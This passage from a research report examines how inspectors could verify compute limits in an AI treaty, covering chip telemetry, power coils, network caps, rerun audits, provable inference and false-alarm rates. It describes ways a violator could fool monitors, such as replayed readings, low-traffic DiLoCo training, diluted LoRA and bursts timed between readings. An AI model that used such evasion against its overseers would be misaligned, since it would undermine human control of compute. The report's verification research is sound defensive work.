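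The three computing puzzles have to run continuously, which uses power and slows the chip's real work. The memory test runs only occasionally and has almost no effect on speed, as long as the permitted model fits in the remaining space. The fingerprint in the answer identifies the model of GPU but not the individual chip, so an operator could use a spare H100 to answer for another one. Monfared and colleagues accept this weakness because they aim to rule out other kinds of hardware, but it would matter under a treaty that limits what each chip may do.

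### Why detecting training isn't enough for a threshold

Detecting training on one chip would show a violation of an inference-only rule, but not of a FLOP threshold. Suppose a detector correctly reports that 1,000 chips in a data centre spent 29 days training. At the speed assumed earlier, this could be a single run of 10^24 FLOP, which the MIRI draft forbids. It could also be 200 separate jobs on five chips each, with each job below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires approval. The readings from each chip might look much the same in both cases.

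To tell prohibited training from permitted inference, inspectors need to know which chips worked on the same model, for how long, and how fast. Chip readings are most useful for measuring speed.

Nvidia's chips contain counters that allow a fairly good estimate of how fast a chip is computing. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) combine two of them: the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are active, and the clock speed. If those circuits are active half the time and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum, the chip is working at about 45% of its peak speed. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, that is 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

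In controlled tests, this estimate came within 2 percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding, the extra operations a chip performs because it multiplies matrices in blocks of fixed size. Across 608 production training jobs, the estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the figures that the jobs' own software reported. Some of the disagreement came from errors in that software. One job on 288 chips reported 54% of peak speed when the counters showed about 26%, because the software had overcounted the model's operations. A developer's declaration can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even when the developer is honest.

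The same paper mentions that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters averaged about 20% of peak speed over two weeks, counting only the minority of jobs with a reported figure. This is half the speed assumed in the earlier sections, so inspectors who know the exact number of chip-days can still only roughly estimate FLOP.

The counters have three limitations for a treaty. They don't distinguish training from inference, so inspectors would have to combine them with a classifier. They also give a percentage of peak speed, which inspectors can convert into FLOP only if they know which number format the chip is using, because an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Finally, Nvidia designed the method for operators who want to find waste in their own clusters and so have no reason to falsify the readings.

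### Estimating FLOP from power alone

An outside power meter would be harder to falsify than a counter, and every operation uses some energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examine how tightly a perfect meter could limit hidden computation. They assume inspectors know how much declared work ran and ask how much more could have run without making the energy total look suspicious.

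The amount of undeclared work that an energy measurement could miss depends on how much the energy per operation can vary. On an A100, it varied about 13-fold between number formats and nearly twofold with the values of the numbers multiplied. For 16-bit work alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A chip that performs 10^18 declared 16-bit operations could therefore use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 million joules. If inspectors have to accept the higher figure and the work used only the lower one, about 1.1 million joules could have powered undeclared work. The chip's spare time also limits how much undeclared work it could do.

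Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a share of everything the chip could have computed in its declared format. They then add assumptions one by one:

| What inspectors know or assume, besides total energy | Hidden computation they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% of the chip's capacity |
| Also, how much energy the declared work needs when rerun | 34% |
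| Also, that hidden work uses as much energy per operation as a real language-model layer | 7.1% |
| Also, that the chip's background power is that of a working chip | 5.9% |

The first row means that the meter rules out almost nothing. Its figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are upper limits that real schedules may never reach. In a test, though, the researchers hid computation equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work could have. If inspectors assume that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which is likely for training a large model, the first limit falls from 116% to 66% and the second from 34% to 23%.

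The improvement in the second row requires inspectors to know the clock speed at which the original work ran, which they can't yet determine. A chip's energy per operation changes with its voltage, which rises and falls with its clock speed, so rerunning the work isn't informative if the original speed is unknown, and the limit stays near 100%. An antenna beside the rack might be able to pick up the clock speed, but nobody has shown this for this purpose.

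Even an unexplained 5.9% could reach 10^24 operations in about six days if it applied to each of 100,000 A100s. Kimpson and colleagues don't calculate a limit for a whole site, where the operator could also choose how to distribute work among chips. Their results come from one chip model, and they measured its energy use with the chip's own sensor, which is probably more precise than a meter on the power supply.

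A coil that recognises training within seconds can't measure how large the run is. Inspectors could estimate an upper limit by adding up the time that a trusted detector flags as training and multiplying it by the chip's peak speed. An H100 using 16-bit numbers needs about 11,700 chip-days at peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a site with fewer flagged chip-days hasn't completed such a run, provided the detector missed nothing. But at a site with 100,000 chips, a 3.06% false-positive rate would add about 3,060 chip-days every day, so the total would pass 11,700 in less than four days even if no training took place.

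### Making the readings trustworthy

Before a built-in reading reaches an inspector, a sensor on the chip takes a measurement, the chip's firmware converts it to a number, and a program on the server collects the number and sends it over a network. The operator could interfere at any of these stages. For example, the server could send last week's readings from an approved inference job while the chip trains a model. A better classifier wouldn't help, because those readings did come from inference.

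Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their result depends on. The monitoring program has to read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter. The chip has to sign the readings with a key stored in its hardware, and each signed message has to include a fresh number from the inspector so that the operator can't replay an old one. The server has to start in a way that guarantees it is running the approved monitoring program, because otherwise the operator could substitute a program that labels everything as inference.

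Parts of this already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that Nvidia puts secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. The H100 also has secure boot, which checks Nvidia's signature on the chip's firmware before running it. And it can produce a signed attestation report, which lets someone confirm remotely that the chip is a genuine H100 with approved firmware.

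Current GPUs lack protected counters. Monfared and colleagues write that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the existing counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. A signature doesn't solve this by itself, since it shows which chip sent a number but not whether the number is correct.

#### Attesting to the workload

Attestation could in principle cover the work as well as the chip. The chip or server would calculate a short cryptographic code from the program and weights it loads, sign the code, and send it to inspectors. Inspectors who had already approved that program and those weights for inference would then know what was running without guessing from power or temperature. Under an inference-only rule, this would be much better evidence than any classifier provides. Each chip would have to send signed codes continuously, because it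 could run anything during a gap.

Doing this for large AI systems is still difficult. Ansari cites an earlier assessment that such detailed checks weren't yet possible unless inspectors could see the customer's code or data. According to a 2025 source that Ansari also cites, the protected mode on Nvidia's GPUs couldn't yet cover a job running on several chips, but Nvidia planned to add this in its next generation. A large model needs several chips even for inference, so attestation without that feature could cover only small jobs.

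Physical attacks are the more serious problem if the operator is a government. Monfared and colleagues point to repeated successful attacks on the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors, and to recent low-cost attacks on Nvidia's. Nvidia says its design doesn't try to stop advanced physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers never touch the hardware, but a state suspected of breaking a treaty has the chips in its own buildings and can take them to a laboratory.

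#### Seals and new chips

A tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed case that shows whether anyone has opened it, makes such attacks riskier. Seals on nuclear equipment work the same way. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, because no enclosure could be certain to keep out a determined state. An inspector who found a broken seal would ask questions and replace the chip. External coils would also need seals, since an operator could move a coil to another cable or feed a false signal into the recorder.

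More ambitious designs add another processor inside the enclosure. It would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip, count the FLOP, and destroy its own keys if someone broke in. Its designers recommend open-source components so that anyone can examine them, which could matter a great deal to the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust Nvidia's keys. No finished version exists, and the designers say that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

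Another design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each has an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. At up to 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would take less than 1% of an H100. The hardware itself would then enforce a FLOP threshold, although the chip would still need a way to identify which operations belong to a training run.

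Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the world's chips to have it. At that pace, an agreement signed today could start relying on metering sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034. Governments could shorten the wait by retiring older chips, at great expense.

### What the host has to allow

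No method in this section works without the host's consent, apart from espionage. The table shows what each would require.

| Method | What someone has to install | What the host has to accept | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Monitoring software on every server | Continuous reporting, and chips with protected counters | Software works; protected counters don't exist |
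| FLOP estimates from counters (Pedersen and colleagues) | Monitoring software on every server | The same, plus disclosure of number formats | In use at Nvidia, without protection against forgery |
| Current coil with a classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | A coil and recorder for each monitored chip | Foreign equipment inside the racks, probably with inspectors on site | Tested on one H200 |
| Current coil with a declaration (Kimpson) | The same | The same, plus declared work and clean reference recordings | Tested on 23.4 hours of recordings |
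| Timed puzzles (Monfared and colleagues) | Software that answers the tests | Lost computing time or memory | Laboratory tests; no error rates |
| Sealed metering processor (Ansari) | New hardware around every chip | Replacement or modification of existing chips | Design stage |

Software is by far the easiest to install. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects similar readings from more than 100,000 GPUs, but a rival government would be relying on readings from servers the suspect controls. Software may be enough for a cloud company that wants to know whether its customers are training models, since the customers don't control the servers.

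Coils avoid that problem but take a lot of work to install. Gargiulo and Kulp's H200 is a plug-in card with its own power cable. Chips in large training clusters are often modules that get power through a shared circuit board, so they may have no separate cable to clip a coil around. A coil on the supply to a whole server would record several chips at once, and nobody has published detection rates for that arrangement.

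Inspectors might not have to monitor every chip. If a prohibited run uses 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, placing coils on 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of monitoring at least one chip in the run. But the operator would see the coils and could keep the run away from them. To prevent this, inspectors could attach identical sealed boxes to all the chips and put working coils in only some, or move the coils without notice.

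The host also has to consider what the readings could reveal. Once-a-second readings contain little that a competitor could use. Fast measurements of current are more sensitive, because other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models and even some of their weights. But inspectors may not need that speed. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier did almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. A sealed recorder that discards the other readings, or sends out only the classifier's result, would reveal less. The host could reasonably ask to examine the recorder before installing it, and the inspectors would then need to check that nobody had altered it during the examination.

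## Watching network traffic and rechecking declared work

A training run too large for one chip has to send data along cables, where inspectors can measure it without relying on the chip's own reports. Heavy traffic is a good sign of training today, though engineers keep finding ways to train with less. Inspectors can learn more from the traffic's content, because they can rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether they get the same result. But the content includes model weights and customers' text, which no government will want a rival to read.

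### Where the data goes

Chips that share one copy of a model exchange a lot of data in both training and inference, so the traffic between groups of chips that each hold a full copy is more useful for telling the two apart.

Suppose several such groups train a trillion-parameter model and use two bytes for each gradient. One full set of gradients is then 2 terabytes (TB). After every step, each group has to send its set and receive the combined result, so 2 TB travels in each direction. If a step takes 10 seconds, each group needs 200 gigabytes per second each way.

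Groups of chips doing inference need only receive prompts and return answers, which take up little space. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token needs 17 bits, so a million tokens take about 2 megabytes, or perhaps 4 megabytes as ordinary text. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026; supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher) estimates that current hardware handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. A group of 72 chips would therefore need around 1.4 megabytes per second, about 140,000 times less than the training group.

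Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured a similar ratio on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers on average, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes. A busier chatbot would send more text and narrow the gap somewhat.

### What an outsider could learn from external links

The traffic on fibre-optic cables leaving a site is usually encrypted, but a spy who taps them can still see how much data travels and when, and often where it goes. If the site serves chatbot users, its traffic should rise and fall over the day. If two data centres are training one model together, they should exchange bursts of similar size in both directions at regular intervals. Watching external traffic could therefore help catch a violator who divides a training run among several sites.

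Watching network traffic is much less useful against a run in one building. A 29-day run with 10-second steps has about 250,000 steps, so each group in the example above sends 500 petabytes, all on cables inside the building. The run needs only training text from outside. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 30 TB, which can arrive months earlier or on hard drives. The finished weights take up 2 TB and may never leave the building.

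Such amounts are easy to miss in a large service's ordinary traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, who study how to prevent the theft of model weights from data centres, say that inference servers now generate about 1 TB of tokens a day. The operator can also add filler data to an encrypted link to keep its traffic volume constant.

### Training with less traffic

Groups of chips can train a model together without combining their gradients after every step. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before the groups average the changes they have made.

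Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo to try to hide a training run from their own monitor. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the two servers, first normally and then with the servers exchanging data only every 500 steps. Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the model still learned. The monitor still raised an alarm because each exchange produced a burst of 150–200 MB per second. The two servers were in the same cluster, so the experiment didn't test training over long distances.

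*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, reviews earlier tests of two techniques for cutting traffic. DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million parameters. For a model with 1.1 billion, it did slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges and worse still with 500. A separate technique compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning without hurting the result. Scher and Thiergart think the two techniques together could probably cut traffic by a factor of 10,000, though they admit that simply multiplying the savings is imprecise.

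If the trillion-parameter run used both techniques, with 500 steps between exchanges and hundredfold compression, each group would send 20 gigabytes every 83 minutes. That averages 4 megabytes per second, only about three times what the 72-chip inference group needs. DiLoCo might not work at that size, since the tests described here used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. But there are newer methods, such as Streaming DiLoCo from 2025, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention but didn't test.

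Reinforcement learning traffic also resembles inference traffic, except when new weights are delivered after each update. Developers can shrink these deliveries with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small number of weights. If these weights amount to 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, each delivery takes 1.4 gigabytes instead of 140. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether limits on traffic would stop either reinforcement learning or LoRA.

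### Capping the links between groups

Under the interconnect limits described earlier, a very slow link connects each small group of chips to everything else. If the link can't carry training traffic, inspectors don't have to recognise that traffic. Scher and Thiergart use Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B to calculate how slow the link should be.

Scher and Thiergart choose groups of 128 H100s because Meta spread each copy of the model over that many chips for most of its training. Each step took about 6.2 seconds and produced roughly 810 gigabytes of gradients, so ordinary training needed 131 gigabytes per second each way. Inference needs at most 85 kilobytes per second. They then suppose that a violator exchanges updates a hundred times less often and compresses them a hundredfold, reducing traffic to 13.1 megabytes per second. Even then, a link limited to 1 megabit (125 kilobytes)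 per second would make training about a hundred times slower.

They also consider pipeline parallelism, in which each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. A huge model spread over 128 groups would process 12.5 tokens per second through a 1-megabit link, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's run processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

The cap would also hinder honest operators, who would need 75 days to load the 405-billion-parameter model through it. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening a faster link occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours, but a violator could use the same opening to exchange updates. One fix Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose is to send weights first to a server that inspectors trust, which would check that the model is approved before passing the weights on.

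A 1-megabit cap may also be too tight for new hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit eight times as high, 1 megabyte per second, and even that is below their own estimate of 1.4 megabytes per second for a fast 72-chip group. Compression would help, since Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably shrink from 17 bits to less than one.

The difference between the two caps could matter a lot at the MIRI draft's threshold. Suppose a violator trains a 20-billion-parameter model to 10^24 FLOP on eight groups of 128 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, this takes 28 days without a cap. The table shows the training time under each cap, assuming hundredfold compression, chips that keep computing during each exchange, and steps of 4 million tokens.

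| Steps between exchanges | Cap of 1 megabyte per second | Cap of 125 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 77 days | 620 days |
| 500 | 28 days | 155 days |

One group working alone would finish in 226 days, as calculated earlier, so the violator gains little or nothing by linking eight groups under the tighter cap. The looser cap might not slow the run at all, though the table does not include any loss in model quality.

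With 500 steps between exchanges and the looser cap, each group would send about 2.5 gigabytes an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor also raises an alarm above 2 gigabytes an hour, which would narrowly catch this. But in their tests, image generation sent up to 700 kilobytes per second, and a service running steadily at that rate would also send about 2.5 gigabytes an hour. Inspectors could look at the direction of the traffic, because images mostly leave a group while updates go both ways.

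A violator might also get around the cap with a hidden radio. Scher and Thiergart warn that one as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, could be enough to connect a group to a training run. They suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor has a more basic weakness because it is software on the operator's own servers, and they call it trivially spoofable. It also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so an operator could send short bursts between readings. A hard cap built into the network equipment wouldn't have this timing problem.

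Even a perfect cap would be less useful if most of the compute used for training shifted to generating synthetic data, which the cap wouldn't slow. Scher and Thiergart consider this shift possible.

### How feasible the network signals are

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of verification methods. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means the method is either very difficult technically or politically intractable. Their time estimates cover design and implementation, and assume governments act with the urgency of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of these ratings.

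| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on traffic between servers | High | Under 1 year |
| Network equipment that enforces limits between groups | High | 1–2 years |
| Traffic within a server | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Number of chips in a job | Low | Under 1 year |
| Rerunning part of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust, for the reruns | Medium | 1–6 years |
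| Accounting for all chip time | Medium | Under 1 year |

Traffic within a server rates lower than traffic between servers because training and inference both produce a lot of it. The number of chips in a job is easy to count, but it rates low because a government that controls every customer can present one job on 1,000 chips as 50 jobs on 20 chips each. A commercial cloud company can learn something from the count because its customers are mostly unrelated.

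### Commit, sample, rerun, compare

A cap or a traffic meter depends only on the amount of data. A network tap copies the data itself, so inspectors can check what the chips were doing. The difficulty is letting inspectors check the data without reading it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a four-step procedure.

First, the operator commits to a record. The tap copies all traffic into and out of a group of servers and computes hashes of it, short codes that change completely if anyone alters a single bit. Inspectors receive only the signed hashes. The operator keeps the data, along with a log matching each request to the traffic that answered it. If the operator changes the data later, it will no longer match the hashes.

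Inspectors then choose parts of the record at random. The operator doesn't know in advance which parts they will choose, so any false entry could be caught. If one entry in 100,000 is false, inspectors need a sample of about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. A sample that large has to be checked automatically, and the *system overview* envisages screening millions of workloads a day.

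For the rerun, the operator loads the chosen entries and the declared model and software into a sealed computing facility with no outside connection. The facility's machines hash the entries to confirm that they are the ones the operator committed to, then run the model again on the same prompts.

Finally, the machines compare the new output with the recorded output. If the operator declared the traffic to be a chatbot's answers but it consisted of gradients or came from a different model, the rerun won't reproduce it. Only an agreed result leaves the facility, such as whether the two outputs matched.

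Inspectors can check declared training in much the same way. They start from one saved checkpoint, rerun a short stretch of training and see whether it leads to the next checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each declared run should start from random weights generated from an agreed seed. Otherwise an operator could split a prohibited run into several smaller ones and declare each separately.

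### When an honest rerun doesn't match

Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many users' requests it is processing together. This usually doesn't affect the text, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then be different. Inspectors would therefore accuse honest operators if they reran declared work and insisted on identical text.

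One remedy is software that always does the operations in the same order. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use such software for their training runs, and Thinking Machines reports an overhead of 5%.

Inspectors can also check each token separately. They feed the recorded answer back into the model and test whether each token was a plausible choice given the recorded text before it, so one difference doesn't affect the rest. Chatbots usually choose among the likely tokens with some randomness, and a cheating operator could hide data in those choices. If the operator also has to record the random seed, very few choices remain plausible. Rinberg and colleagues use this to catch stolen weights disguised as text, since a piece of a weight file would almost never match the tokens that the model and seed allow.

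Some mismatches will still have innocent causes. The *system overview* gives as examples a cosmic ray that flips a bit and evaluation software that mishandles an unusual case. A failed comparison doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the operator cheated.

### Keeping the weights secret

Rerunning an answer requires the model's weights, the user's full prompt and the random seed. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures, a government would guard such information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. To allow rechecking, the government would have to load all of it into a facility that a rival helped to build.

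When declared work is rechecked, the operator would worry that the inspectors' chips might leak secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the operator's chips might report a false match. The *system overview* proposes that different machines, each trusted by a different party, repeat the same computation and cross-check the results. Simple analogue parts that both sides can examine would control what leaves the facility. The network taps would be circuits that nobody can reprogram, which leaves little for a hacker to attack.

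Storage is another constraint, because the operator has to keep the recorded data or be able to reproduce it exactly. Keeping 1 TB of text a day is easy, but gradient traffic at 200 gigabytes per second would add up to about 17 petabytes a day for every group. Taps are therefore much better suited to sites that declare only inference.

### Work that leaves no record

A network tap records only the traffic that passes through it. If 128 chips share a fast internal network and the tap is on the link outside, the chips could train a model for weeks without sending anything through the tap. Inspectors could recompute every recorded answer, find that they all match, and still miss the training.

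Inspectors therefore also have to account for the chips' time. They estimate how long the recorded work should have taken and subtract that from the time the chips were available. If too little time is left for a prohibited run, the operator has shown there wasn't one.

Accounting for chip time becomes difficult at low compute thresholds. If 2% of the time on 100,000 chips is unexplained, that equals the full use of 2,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Honest work can leave much bigger gaps than 2%. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, chips repeat some calculations to save memory, so a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP actually takes 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would need to know about such practices to tell whether the missing time was suspicious.

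### FlashProve and what a proof covers

Cryptography could remove the need for a sealed facility. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation gave a particular result. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing its secret inputs.

Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After the commitment, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

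Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Rinberg and colleagues' 1 TB of tokens a day is about 500 billion tokens at two bytes each, and proving all of them would take about 53,000 H100s running continuously. Proving a random one in a thousand responses would add about 7% to the GPU time used for inference. The *system overview* aims for verification equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Another recent proof system, *Sable* (2026), takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it proves.

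Rounding also causes a problem for proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services use rounded floating-point numbers. The two versions can diverge on long texts, and then an honest provider can't produce a proof.

Song's own system checks random pieces of the real computation and allows for rounding. It made no false rejections in about 3.8 million test checks. But at its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation for every response and still pass. Stricter settings are available, but reducing the share a provider can skip from a half to a tenth makes proving take 6.6 times as much work.

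None of these systems proves that a site did no other computation. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and attaches a valid proof to every response. The operator could answer users with 60,000 chips and train a model on the other 40,000, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours, and every proof would still be valid. Song states that such a proof is about possession of a valid computation, "not about which GPU executed what". The operator could also have produced the responses on chips in another country.

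The proofs establish a minimum amount of inference, because a valid record takes at least as much computation to produce as honest inference. To calculate the maximum amount of training from this, inspectors would need to know the number and speed of the operator's chips and account for the computation used to generate the proofs.

### Prototypes so far

Amodo Design, the engineering firm that tried to wipe a rack's memory, has also built hardware to limit network traffic and taps to record it. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo's 2026 prototype limits each server tray's bandwidth with data processing units, which are programmable network cards that can control traffic separately from the server's main processor. A group called Ulyssean also built network taps, in 2025.

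Sarbakysh and Moskvin have published the code for their four-GPU test, and they estimate that one engineer could install similar software at a company in a few weeks. Such software could be useful fairly soon between parties that mostly trust each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want it tested on modern hardware, against attempts to defeat it, and on a wider range of workloads, including reinforcement learning, before anyone relies on it against a hostile government.

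FlashProve's code is public too, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running program all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

AI developers have commercial reasons to pay for some of this work. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that verifiable inference would also help them detect insiders who tamper with a deployed model. They have much less reason to pay for a sealed facility that two rival governments could both trust. Scher and Thiergart think building one could take up to six years, even with strong political support.

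## How many alarms would be false

All the methods described so far make mistakes. Inspectors would mostly use them on sites that obey the rules, so even an accurate method can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### One violator among 1,000 sites

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites and one of them is secretly training a prohibited model. The base rate, meaning the share of monitored sites that are in violation, is 0.1%. Inspectors check each site once with a test as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's chip-telemetry classifier, which detects 98.9% of training and has a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The test will almost certainly flag the site in violation, but it will also flag about 31 of the 999 compliant sites, so each alarm has about a 3% chance of being correct.

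Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easy to extend:

- odds of a violation after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The odds before the alarm are 1 to 999. Dividing 98.9% by 3.06% gives about 32, so the alarm raises the odds to 32 to 999, a probability of about 3%.

These rates come from 30-second windows of laboratory readings from machines with at most eight chips. Applying them to whole sites is only an illustration, because nobody has published either rate for a site.

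In the laboratory data, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged contained training. The error rates are the same as in the 1,000-site example, but more than half of the laboratory recordings were of training, so there were fewer windows without training to flag by mistake.

If a second test with the same rates must also flag a site, the odds that an alarm is right go up by another factor of 32, and it is right about 51% of the time. With a third test, it is right about 97% of the time. This assumes the tests are independent, which here means that an innocent site flagged by one test is no more likely than any other innocent site to be flagged by the next. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate.

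| Share of sites in violation | One test | Two tests agree | Three tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 51% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The base rate, meaning the share of sites that are cheating, matters as much as the quality of the test, and nobody knows what it would be. Two parties could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about the same alarm. A government that thinks one in ten of its rival's sites is cheating would conclude that the site probably is, while a neutral party that thinks the share is one in 1,000 would conclude that it probably isn't.

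The lack of an alarm can be much stronger evidence than an alarm. In the 1,000-site example, a site that passes one test has only about a 1 in 88,000 chance of being the violator. But that assumes the violator isn't disguising its training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43% of the training under the most effective disguise they tested. At that detection rate, a site that passes would have a 1 in 1,700 chance of being the violator, which isn't much lower than the 1 in 1,000 chance before the test.

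### Screening a country's electricity meters

Parshall examines using electricity data to find hidden groups of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock. But about 943,000 American commercial buildings, 16% of the total, average more than 25 kilowatts, so the amount of power alone is weak evidence of a hidden group.

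A steady load is a better sign, because most businesses close at night. Parshall suggests flagging buildings whose average load is more than 90% of their peak. In a collection of real meter readings, 6 of the 796 buildings that average over 50 kilowatts were that steady. In a computer model of the national building stock, about 8 of 492,000 such buildings were. If the rate from the real meters applied to all 492,000, Parshall's test would flag about 3,700.

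These estimates differ by a factor of almost 500, even though data on ordinary buildings are plentiful. The true number is hard to guess because the real readings come from a sample that doesn't represent the whole country, and a model could easily leave out unusual buildings.

The screen also can't find chips that share a meter with a large factory. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts, and Parshall estimates that finding at least one site in a covert network would in many scenarios take on the order of 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the American workplace-safety agency makes now. Nearly all the visits would find nothing, which may be acceptable if a wasted visit takes only a few hours of an inspector's time.

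### When the tests are wrong together

The figures of 51% and 97% are probably too optimistic, because an innocent site usually triggers an alarm for a reason, and the same reason may cause a false alarm on the next test.

Kimpson and colleagues showed this with simulated power readings. They built three decision rules, each of which separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then tried the rules on five loads that weren't training, including a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, an oscillating power controller, and an inference service that received its requests in regular bursts. Each rule classified all five as training in at least 97% of the recordings, so requiring the three rules to agree would have removed few of these false alarms. Even a better rule couldn't distinguish two loads that produce the same power readings.

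A few innocent sites whose work triggers a false positive on every test are enough to undo most of the benefit of extra tests. The table includes some of these sites and assumes that one site in 1,000 is a violator and that each test still has a false-positive rate of 3.06%.

| Innocent sites that fool every test | One test | Two tests agree | Three tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% | 97% |
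| 1 | 3% | 34% | 49% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% | 9% |

New hardware and software could also cause shared errors. If 200 data centres install the same chip in the same month, and it is new to every detector, several kinds of detector could raise alarms at all 200. Inspectors might reasonably guess that the new chip was responsible. A violator that expected this could start training in the same month.

Unusual but lawful work is harder to recognise as the cause of a false alarm because it may occur at only one site. Rahman and Tajdari looked at how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training jobs they chose as difficult cases, 101 fell within the range for training. Some of the closest matches were language models processing prompts. If several tests relied on this ratio, they could all flag the same company for a service that reads long documents.

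Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known false signals for each site, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves. Inspectors would need access to the site's hardware to make the list. An operator who knew the list could adjust a training run to match one of its signals.

Inspectors would do better to combine tests that fail in different cases. A physics simulation may have the same power rhythm as training, but it doesn't include the weight update that Gargiulo and Kulp's current coil can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly point out that a hidden data centre that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power, and vice versa.

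Different sensors can still share a weakness. The telemetry classifier and the coil both did worst on "diluted LoRA", in which an operator trains a small number of weights between long stretches of inference. The classifier detected 43% of these recordings and the coil, without its extra rule for spotting weight updates, as few as 48%. At least one of them would catch about 70% if their misses were independent, but no more than the coil's 48% if they missed the same runs.

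### Testing every five minutes

A monitor that runs continuously can raise many false alarms even if its error rate is low. Kimpson and colleagues set their site power meter to allow false alarms on 1% of five-minute recordings. A day has 288 such recordings, so a site doing no prohibited training would set off about three false alarms a day, and 1,000 such sites would set off about 2,900.

The software reduces the number of false alarms by combining evidence over time. For each recording, it calculates p, the share of recordings of permitted inference that would look at least as much like training. It converts each p into a score, 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiplies the scores together. A typical recording of permitted inference, with p = 0.5, scores 0.7 and makes the product smaller. A recording with p = 0.01 scores 5. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, so five of those in a row would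 be enough.

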